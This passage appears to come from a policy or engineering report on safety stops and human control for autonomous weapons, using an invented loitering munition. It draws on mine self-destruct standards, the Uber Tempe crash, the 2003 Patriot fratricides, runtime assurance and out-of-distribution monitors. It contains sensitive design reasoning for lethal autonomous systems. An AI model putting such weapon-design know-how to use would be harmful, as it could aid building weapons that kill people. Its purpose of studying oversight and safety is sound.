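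Cruise was under pressure not to have its taxis wait. Stranded taxis had blocked streets before, and the company had drawn heavy criticism for it, which Koopman suspects influenced the design. A munition has a stronger reason to keep moving, because it can't stand still in the air. The closest it can come to waiting is to circle with its firing circuit disabled. Circling uses up the battery and gives the enemy time to shoot the munition down, but in either case the operator loses only a munition.

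The taxi's choice of manoeuvre is the part of this case that applies best to weapons. The taxi relied on the same perception software that had just lost track of the pedestrian. Her legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The dragging ended because of a much simpler measurement, which showed a wheel spinning faster than the car was moving. Without it, the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet. A munition that has just mistaken a tractor for a tank should use its position, height and remaining battery to fly to a place the unit picked on a map before launch, rather than rely on the same classifier to find an empty field.

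Accidents like this are too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. There is also little evidence on how well the new software works. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had ceased operations and had no systems on public roads.

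### The numerical standard for mines

Some munitions never find a target and land unexploded. Armies have had this problem with landmines for much longer, and for mines the law sets numerical limits. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, belongs to the same UN convention under which states have been negotiating about autonomous weapons. Its technical annex covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and those laid by hand outside marked and guarded areas. At least 90% of activated mines must self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days.

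For 10,000 mines, this means that at most 1,000 may remain undestroyed after 30 days and at most 10 may still work after 120. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the backup has to disable 990 of the remaining 1,000, or 99%. In general, with $q_1$ as the share of mines that the first mechanism misses and $q_2$ as the share of those that the backup also misses,

$$q_1 \times q_2 \le 0.001$$

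The backup can be less reliable if the first mechanism is more reliable. If only 200 of the 10,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable 190 of them, or 95%. The calculation assumes that every undestroyed mine would otherwise work and that none self-destructs after day 30. Some mines are duds from the start, so the backup actually has to disable slightly fewer.

The protocol requires two mechanisms of different kinds, whereas the December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons accepted any one mechanism. The pairing is clever because the backup takes effect when something runs out, such as a battery. Suppose the self-destruct timer and the fuze both need that battery. If it dies early, the mine can't destroy itself, but the same fault triggers the backup, so the mine can't explode under anyone either.

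Another provision bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device, a trap that goes off when someone tampers with the mine, can still work after the mine has deactivated. A munition with a tamper switch would need the same rule, because a weapons developer could easily overlook the switch, and a stop that disables only the main fuze would leave the munition able to kill whoever picks it up.

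The precedent has limits. The annex counts only mines that still work, so up to 990 inert mines full of explosive could lie among the 10 live ones, and a farmer can't tell which is which. For scattered mines meant for vehicles, which are closer to the invented munition, the protocol gives no percentages and requires the mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". Its deadlines are months long because it deals with abandoned weapons.

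Within those limits, a buyer can use the figures as a starting point. If none of the 40 munitions finds a target, then at the mine standard at most 4 would fail to self-destruct, and an average of 0.04 would stay live after the backup, or one live munition in every 25 such operations. The buyer should demand much shorter deadlines than 30 and 120 days, because the munition has no further use after its hour in the air.

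Whether the first mechanism should destroy the munition or only neutralise it depends on who is nearby. An explosion keeps the electronics and the classifier out of enemy hands but can kill a passer-by. Musandu (2014) proposed that a weapon should disarm itself if people who are not hostile get hold of it and self-destruct if hostile forces do. This requires the weapon to tell a farmer from a soldier, but an error in that kind of judgement may be the reason it needs to be stopped.

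Stops can also conflict in the proposal. Under its rules, a weapon that can no longer move meets the conditions for both disarming and self-destruction. When two rules apply at once, the controller cancels both actions and waits for new data. That is reasonable if one of the rules permits an attack, but here it could leave a broken-down weapon armed. A developer who combines several stops needs to rank them, with disarming first because self-destruction is the only other stop it rules out.

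### From safe state and time to type

During the hypothetical munition's dive, a command can turn it away until 5 seconds before impact and disarm it until 1 second before. One button can do both if the munition always disarms before it turns. It should disarm first because a munition that turns too late misses the tractor but may hit the farmhouse next to it. If the operator suspects that the classifier is at fault, a second command should make the rest of the fleet require human approval again.

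The table applies the same reasoning to other deployments. "Time to manoeuvre" means enough time for the weapon to turn away or for a human to take over the decision. "Time for a signal" means only enough time for an electrical change inside the weapon.

| Situation and safe state | Time to manoeuvre | Time for a signal | No time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun under attack: still firing at missiles | Human approval for doubtful targets only | Abort of the one engagement | Limits on what the gun may shoot at |
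| Sentry gun near a village: holding fire, guard alerted | Return to human approval | Hold fire | Human approval for every shot from the start |
| Munition over farmland: disarmed, on empty ground | Disable the firing circuit, abort, fly to a field chosen before launch | Disable the firing circuit | Limits on area, flight time and number of attacks |
| Munition over a town: disarmed, flying on to empty ground | The same, or manual takeover if the video is good; no power cut or flight termination over houses | Disable the firing circuit | No attacks there without human approval |
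| Munition over empty sea: disarmed, in the water | Disable the firing circuit, then terminate the flight | Disable the firing circuit | Limits on area and target type |
| Munition at the end of its flight: unable to explode | Self-destruct if nobody can be near, otherwise self-neutralisation | Self-neutralisation | Self-deactivation when the battery runs out |

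## Whether a human can intervene in time

Most of the stops chosen for the invented munition work only when an operator presses a button. The operator must first notice that something is wrong, understand what it is and decide to act, and each step uses up part of the dive.

### A time budget for one dive

An abort takes up 5 of the dive's 30 seconds, which leaves 25 seconds for the video to reach the operator and for everything the operator does. The table divides up that time for an operator who watches one munition and for an operator who watches eight. All the values are invented:

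| Step | One munition | Eight munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 1 s | 1 s |
| Operator notices that something is wrong | 8 s | 25 s |
| Operator understands the situation and decides | 5 s | 5 s |
| Operator presses the button | 1 s | 1 s |
| Command reaches the munition | 1 s | 1 s |
| Munition turns away | 4 s | 4 s |
| **Total** | **20 s** | **37 s** |

An operator watching one munition finishes with 10 seconds to spare. If the operator is watching eight, the munition would hit the tractor 7 seconds before it could finish turning away. Disarming it without turning it would take 4 seconds less but would still be 3 seconds too late. Apart from noticing the error, the steps needed to turn the munition away take 12 seconds, so the operator has at most 18 seconds to notice the error, or 22 if the munition only has to disarm.

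Noticing takes longer with eight munitions because the operator is usually looking at another screen. An operator who checks the eight screens in turn, for 5 seconds each, leaves every screen unwatched for 35 seconds at a time, which is longer than a dive. Dives can also overlap. If each munition dives once, at a random moment during the hour, a given dive has about an 11% chance of overlapping with at least one of the other seven. A column of vehicles would make overlaps much more common, because several munitions would find targets at the same time.

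An average that fits into the dive doesn't mean that every intervention will. Suppose the time to notice follows an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times. With an average of *m* seconds, the chance of needing more than *t* seconds is

$$P(T>t)=e^{-t/m}$$

The operator with one munition (*m* = 8) then needs more than the available 18 seconds in about 11% of dives, and the operator with eight (*m* = 25) in about 49%. Jamming blocks 15% of the aborts that are sent in time. The first operator would therefore prevent about 76% of wrong attacks and the second about 44%. A contract should specify the share of interventions that must succeed, because an average time does not show how often they fail.

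These figures also hold only if the error is visible as soon as the dive begins. If the operator can recognise the tractor only from 500 m away, 10 seconds remain, which is too short because the steps other than noticing the error take 12 seconds.

### The Uber test car

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, provides measured times for some of these steps. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recordings:

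| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 s | Changes the label to "other", meaning an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Changes the label to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
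| 1.5 s | Returns to "other" and plans a path around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Returns to "bicycle", calculates that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for 1 second, without an alarm | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 s | | Turns the steering wheel |

The car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop short of the woman. The alarm sounded about 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see her and start to respond.

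The recordings also show how fast this operator could react. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert sounded because the automated system was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. Just before impact, she turned the wheel about 1 second after looking up. She had little to decide either time, because the alert meant she had to take over and, in the crash, a person was directly in front of the car. An operator who has to tell a tractor from a tank on a video screen will probably need longer. These are only two reactions by one person, so a developer needs to time many operators using the actual weapon.

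The alarm came so late partly because Uber feared that the car would brake hard for hazards that didn't exist. The company built in the 1-second pause so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted the operator when the pause began. The software also discarded the woman's previous positions each time it changed her label, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path.

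An alert at the first detection would have left 3.5 seconds to begin braking, just enough for an operator who responds in 3 seconds. An object whose label keeps changing is a better reason for an alarm, because such objects are rarer and alerting the operator to every object near the road would be useless. An alarm for changing labels might also be useful on a munition whose classifier alternates between "armoured vehicle" and "truck". It would not reveal a consistent error, such as a classifier confidently labelling a tractor as an armoured vehicle throughout.

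The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but both were off while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, too late for a driver who takes 3 seconds to respond. The automatic brakes would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, which is an argument for adding stops that don't need a human to trigger them.

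### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system, which did not depend on modern machine learning, shot down two allied aircraft. In the better-documented case, the crew had far more time than the Uber operator. Hawley (2017) has studied such systems for more than 35 years, much of that time as a US Army psychologist. He explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

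The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the official inquiry, the battery's crew saw on their display the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

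The crew thus had time to refuse but little reason to doubt the symbol. The inquiry board found several causes:

- The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land.
- The aircraft's answering device had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded one of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft.
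- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because Patriot would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, the Patriot crew could have been killed while they waited. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

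After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. According to Hawley, batteries therefore kept their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On April 2, a Patriot missile nevertheless destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot.

Accounts of what happened differ. According to the official US Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The reports reinforced one another, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a track where there was no missile. The officer in the command centre said "Bring your launchers to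 ready", intending only to prepare, not to order a launch. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then searched for the missile and found the jet.

If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the command that lifted the hold also started the attack. The standard for factory emergency stops forbids one command from doing both. The official version gives a different warning, that operators can mistake several reports of the same error for independent confirmation.

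An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley calls the recommendation hindsight, and a Central Command spokeswoman said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The two wrong engagements were rare relative to the number of flights but common relative to the number of engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, so there was roughly one wrong engagement per 20,000 flights. But American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, so 18% of those were wrong. An operator who thinks the system is almost always right has the first rate in mind, but the second is the relevant one when the display calls for a launch.

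### Why supervisors stop checking

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. It can lead people to stop monitoring a system, as the Uber operator did, or to accept its recommendations without thinking, as Patriot crews had been encouraged to do. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this.

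Errors are harder to catch when the weapon performs well. The NTSB cites research, including simulations of industrial monitoring, in which people were worse at detecting automation failures when the failures were rare. If 1% of the invented munition's attacks are wrong, an operator who watches eight munitions per operation will see an error about once every 12 or 13 operations. By then the operator may have watched a hundred correct dives and have little practice in stopping a dive.

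Investigators of the Tempe crash found that the operator spent 34% of her time looking down while the car was moving. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. If an operator looked away for that long at the start of the munition's dive, only 3.5 seconds would remain, which is too little time even to disarm it.

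Even soldiers who follow the rules in combat can get bored. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the Army's study of the Patriot accidents, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Skills also fade without practice. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

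These officers were losing situation awareness, which is psychologists' term for perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Hawley writes that operators who mostly watch a machine are slower to detect an abnormal situation and take longer to step back in. A long, uneventful watch would therefore increase both the 8 seconds for noticing and the 5 seconds for deciding in the time budget. A developer who times fresh volunteers during a ten-minute trial will get figures that are too low.

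Uber responded to the crash by putting a second operator in each car, limiting time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, and installing a camera that triggers an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. The Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". For the invented munition, that would mean training operators on simulated attacks in which far more than one target in a hundred is wrong.

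The Army added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. These measures probably help, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

### What the interface must show, and when

The operator of a remote weapon knows only what the interface shows. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, writes that an interface has to let operators monitor the weapon, and deactivate or override it if it doesn't behave as expected. The Patriot missile system's display was weak on monitoring. According to MIT Technology Review, the display presents the computers' conclusions as icons. A missile icon looks the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. The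 Defense Science Board judged the displays poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq.

A designer can work out the requirements by going through the time budget and asking what would shorten each step or make its result more reliable. For the invented munition, the answers might look like this:

| Step | What the interface must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sound an alarm and bring that munition's video to the front | When the software selects a target, before the dive |
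| Understand | Show the object itself next to its label, any recent change of label, the age of the picture, and any check that failed or never took place | Together with the alarm |
| Decide | Count down the seconds left to turn the munition away and the seconds left to disarm it | Throughout the dive |
| Act | Offer one stop button that works in every mode and needs no confirmation | At all times |
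| Take effect | Show whether the munition has received the command and obeyed it, and warn if the link is down | As soon as the munition reports back |

The second row addresses the main weakness in the Tornado case. The missing reply to the electronic query counted as evidence of an enemy, although a broken device or a missing code also produces no reply. A display should distinguish "no reply" from "hostile", and for the munition, "no people detected" from "too dark to detect people". The operator also has to see a camera picture that doesn't depend on the classifier, because video cropped to the detected objects leaves out whatever the software missed.

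The alarm saves the most time. If it cuts the time needed to notice a problem from 25 seconds to 3, which is how long the Uber operator took to respond to an alert, the total for eight munitions falls from 37 seconds to 15. That is less than an operator with a single munition needs without an alarm. Two simultaneous dives would still be a problem, so the software should not let a second munition dive until the operator has dealt with the first, even though the second target may escape during the wait.

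If an alarm sounds for every dive, operators may learn to ignore it, because 99 of 100 dives will be correct. A separate sound for doubtful cases, such as a target whose label keeps changing, would help with errors that show such signs. It would not flag errors the system makes with high confidence, so the operator would still have to look at the picture on every dive.

Developers could also show why the classifier chose its label, for instance by highlighting the parts of the image that influenced it most. Puscas warns that such explanations make the interface more complex, which can compromise human control. An operator with 5 seconds to decide can compare a picture with a label but probably can't study an explanation.

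The weapon can also give the operator more time by waiting. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from an American advocacy group, proposes a legal minimum of 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive it, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The paper argues that without a few seconds to think, operators can end up approving attacks without judging them. But 5 seconds is short if the operator must also notice in that time that they need to act. If the munition waited 5 seconds before diving, the operator of eight munitions would have 35 seconds, but would still need 37 without an alarm.

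The Tornado case only weakly supports such a minimum. ARI writes that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but the British inquiry, which had access to witness statements and recorded flight data, found that the crew had about a minute to decide. By that estimate, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired.

### Whether a veto counts as control

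People disagree about whether watching a weapon and being able to stop it amounts to human control, even when the operator has enough time and a good display. Some think it can, because humans also exercise control beforehand by deciding where and against what the weapon may be used. A 2020 report from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which Puscas quotes, takes this view, saying that effective control "may not necessarily equate to direct, manual control" and can include limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

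They can also point to the risk of waiting for human approval. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this and that the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. Although Hawley is one of the sharpest critics of how the Army used automation, he accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack because human operators could be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot units had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and that none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

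Bode and Watts take the opposite view in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), which catalogues 28 air-defence systems and examines accidents involving four. They argue that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Such operators do little for hours, then have moments to judge whether a computer has made a mistake. Hawley's experience supports this argument. American rules have long required "positive human control" of air defences, but he writes that in practice this may mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He adds that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

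Defenders of the veto can reply that the causes of the Patriot accidents were fixable. The British board thought a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Bode and Watts agree that thorough training is necessary but deny that it would solve the problem. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work.

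The Tornado case is also a difficulty for the critics. According to the British summary, the crew themselves launched the missile, so requiring a human to approve each attack would probably not have saved the aircraft. Bode and Watts can answer that approving an attack is no more meaningful than not vetoing it if the human has no basis for judging it. They would require operators to understand how the system selects targets and what its weaknesses are, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to question the system's choice and abort the attack.

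A buyer can test a particular weapon against these conditions, which is more useful than asking whether a veto counts as control in general. An operator who supervises eight munitions without an alarm has too little time to meet them. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the time but knew too little about the airspace to question the symbol. An operator who watches one munition on clear video could meet all the conditions if trials show that the operator stops wrong attacks.

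## Stops that trigger automatically

An operator can veto an attack only while the radio link works, and jamming cuts the hypothetical munition's link 15% of the time. A stop that triggers on board needs no link and avoids the delay of sending video, waiting for the operator to decide and sending back a command. It can divert the munition as late as 4 seconds before impact and, if the firing circuit drains in a tenth of a second, disarm it until just before it hits. It is hard to find a trigger condition that stops wrong attacks without also stopping correct ones.

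### Timers, boundaries, counters and lost contact

The simplest triggers compare one measured quantity with a fixed limit and use no machine learning. Examples for drones include limits on duration, altitude, speed and area, according to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on an aviation standard they helped to draft.

A timer has to leave enough time for an attack already under way to finish. The munition's flight ends after 60 minutes and a dive takes 30 seconds, so the timer must block new dives from 59 minutes 30 seconds on.

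A boundary needs a margin. If the munition also searches at 50 m/s, it covers 200 m while it turns, and its position estimate may be off by, say, 50 m. It therefore has to start turning 250 m before the edge. In a permitted square 2 km wide, it can search undisturbed only in an inner square 1.5 km wide, which is 56% of the area. The response to reaching the boundary also has to suit the ground below. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of cargo drones in which crossing the boundary ends the flight, so that the drone can't go on to a populated area. This works because the drone's permitted route lies over empty land.

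A counter that limits the whole fleet to four attacks normally depends on the munitions sharing data. The commander can avoid this dependence if, before launch, they give only four of the 40 munitions permission to attack. An operator can later move a permission to another munition, but only after the first one confirms that its permission has been removed. Jamming can then delay an attack but can't raise the total above four.

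A stop can trigger when the munition loses contact with its operator. The operator's station sends a short signal every second, and the munition disarms and breaks off any dive if none arrives for 3 seconds. In 10,000 attempted attacks, jamming would affect 1,500. At the assumed error rate of 1%, 15 of those would be aimed at the wrong target, and the rule would prevent nearly all of them. It would also prevent about 1,485 correct attacks, and an enemy could trigger it at will by jamming. That may be acceptable near a town, but a unit facing tanks in an empty desert would probably reject the rule.

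None of the four triggers reacts to the choice of target, so they can't save a tractor inside the permitted area.

### Runtime assurance step by step

Engineers use a more flexible method for aircraft and robots whose software is too complex to verify. In runtime assurance, a simple monitor watches the complex controller and hands over to a fallback before the machine crosses a limit. In the classic version, engineers have verified both the monitor and the fallback, meaning that they have shown by analysis and testing that each meets its requirements. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out a procedure that repeats many times a second:

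1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where this command would take the machine in the next time step.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the machine within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, a switch discards the command and the fallback takes over.

The third step is what makes the method work. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could still stop it. For a car with speed *v*, braking deceleration *a* and distance *d* to the wall, the monitor has to check that

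$$\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d$$

At 20 m/s, with brakes that deliver 8 m/s², a car needs 25 m to stop, so the monitor has to switch to braking at least 25 m before a wall. If the car starts in a state from which it can stop, and the monitor lets through only commands that lead to another such state, the car never hits the wall, whatever the learned controller outputs. This proof doesn't require verifying the learned controller, but it does depend on the model of the car, and on ice the brakes won't deliver 8 m/s².

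This design, with one complex controller, one simple one and a switch, is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777, for example, runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747, and the second keeps the aircraft within the 747's range of flight conditions.

Even the fallback can be a program that nobody has verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that verification with checks during operation in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. If the fallback does not produce a new safe plan, the machine can follow the last plan that passed the check. In their simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

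Civil aviation has a standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, whose current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). One of its worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the level of assurance that the learned function would otherwise have needed. The designer must also show that, in every condition where the learned function is meant to operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation in that condition.

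A developer can replace the learned controller without repeating the proof for the monitor, which is useful for software that changes every few months. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers who use this method still need some confidence in the controller itself.

### The system that pulls F-16s up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is an example of runtime assurance in which the unverified controller is the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, ordered the student three times over the radio to recover, but could not control the other jet. Auto GCAS rolled the student's F-16 level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

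The system uses the aircraft's position and speed and a digital map of the terrain. It continuously calculates the path the jet would take if the recovery began now, and starts the recovery when that path, with a buffer, touches the terrain. The recovery is always a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that in tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure.

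Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft and can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Both counts are undated. The Air Force was still maintaining the system in March 2026, so the total may be higher by now (U.S. Air Force, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

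Its developers ranked three requirements in an order that looks odd for a system meant to prevent crashes: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues list more detailed rules under these three requirements, including:

- The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose between two levels of protection, or switch the system off.
- The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling.
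- It also stays inactive if a part it depends on has failed, because a faulty attitude sensor could make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.
- It returns control as soon as the jet will clear the terrain.

The developers also had to define when a recovery starts too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers set the limit at 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the jet could still clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a recovery that starts later than that doesn't count as a nuisance. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

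Two of these choices would be wrong for the invented munition. Auto GCAS can shut down after a fault because the pilot is normally still in control. A munition whose operator is cut off has no such backup, so it should be blocked from attacking if its monitor fails. Over farmland, where a needless abort does little harm, preventing harm to civilians should also take priority over not interfering. The F-16's order of priorities makes more sense for a gun defending a ship.

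### From the ground to a civilian

Auto GCAS works largely because the ground is easy to define. It doesn't move, a map can store its shape, and instruments measure the jet's position and speed, so predicting a collision is a geometry problem. Hobbs and colleagues write each limit as a condition φ(*x*) ≥ 0, where *x* is the state of the machine. For an aircraft, φ can be its height above the terrain.

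Nobody can write such a formula for "this person is not a civilian". The answer depends on what the person is doing and may change when a soldier surrenders. No instrument measures whether someone is a civilian, so a monitor would have to infer it from the same kind of images that the classifier uses. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with computer vision. A conventional monitor needs a second way to find out what is going on, but for complex images there is often no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

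The fallback is the easier half for a weapon, because the weapon can refrain from attacking at any time before the point of no return. The developer can also measure something related to the target. For example, a rule that forbids attacks on anything a laser measures as shorter than 6 m would protect many tractors, but not a combine harvester or a bus. The rule would also not take account of who is inside a vehicle that is 6 m or longer.

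Runtime assurance can therefore keep the munition inside its area and ensure that it can reach empty ground after a stop, but it can't yet guarantee that the munition chooses the right target. A developer who applied F3269's coverage rule strictly to target choice would have to forbid the munition from attacking on its own wherever civilians may be present, because no available monitor reliably detects when it has chosen the wrong target.

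### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A developer can at least try to detect when the classifier is working outside its training, where its errors are more likely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes programs that compare each new input with the training data and whose alarms can also prompt developers to retrain the model. Such a program gives every picture *x* a score *s*(*x*) for how unusual it is and raises an alarm if

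$$s(x)>\tau$$

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Lowering τ catches more of the dangerous pictures and also raises more false alarms.

The score can be quite simple. Dario and colleagues built a monitor for software that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. It measured four properties of each picture, including brightness and colour saturation, and rejected pictures whose values were extreme compared with the training data. They tested it against two others on 2,212 artificial pictures, of which the runway detector got about 20% wrong:

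| What the monitor checks | Share of the detector's errors caught | Share of all pictures rejected needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the planned range | 23% | 16% |
| Whether the picture looks unusual | 20% | 15% |
| Whether the detector's internal values look unusual | 20% | 7% |

Using all three monitors together caught about half the errors and needlessly rejected 31% of the pictures. Dario and colleagues think such monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

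The unfamiliarity of a picture doesn't reliably show whether a detector will get it wrong. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor to predict when a detector would miss a person. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people. When the monitor could reject pictures, with false alarms on 5% of the good ones, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the pictures that remained. Three standard methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to about 65%, because most of the missed people were in pictures with nothing unusual about them. In rain, snow and fog, the new monitor helped less, raising the figure from 66.1% to 71.4%.

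Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, show how steep the price of a low threshold can be. Their monitor reads the internal values of a detector that finds road users with a laser scanner, and follows them over several measurements. In a test on 6,019 frames, the best version gave these results:

| Share of frames with a missed road user that the monitor catches | Share of good frames that set off a false alarm |
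|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 90% |

At the last setting the monitor rejects nearly everything. The detector's own confidence was worse than random guessing at predicting misses, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects that the detector is sure about. A version of the monitor that predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead was almost as accurate as one that judged the current frame, although this may be partly because some of the errors had already begun.

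None of these three experiments used military pictures. Finding a person is also an easier task than telling whether that person is a civilian.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better detector would mostly raise false alarms if abnormal inputs are rare. Take a detector that catches 95% of abnormal inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal ones, and assume that 1 input in 1,000 is abnormal. Out of 100,000 inputs:

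- 100 are abnormal, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are normal, and 4,995 of them set off a false alarm.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general, with *p* as the share of abnormal inputs, *c* as the share of those that the detector catches and *f* as the false-alarm rate,

$$P(\text{abnormal}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,c}{p\,c+(1-p)\,f}$$

The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. But if dusk or snow makes half of all inputs abnormal, 95% of alarms are real even at the 5% rate. An alarm from one munition on a clear day is therefore weak evidence of an abnormal input, while alarms from most of the fleet within a few minutes suggest that conditions have changed.

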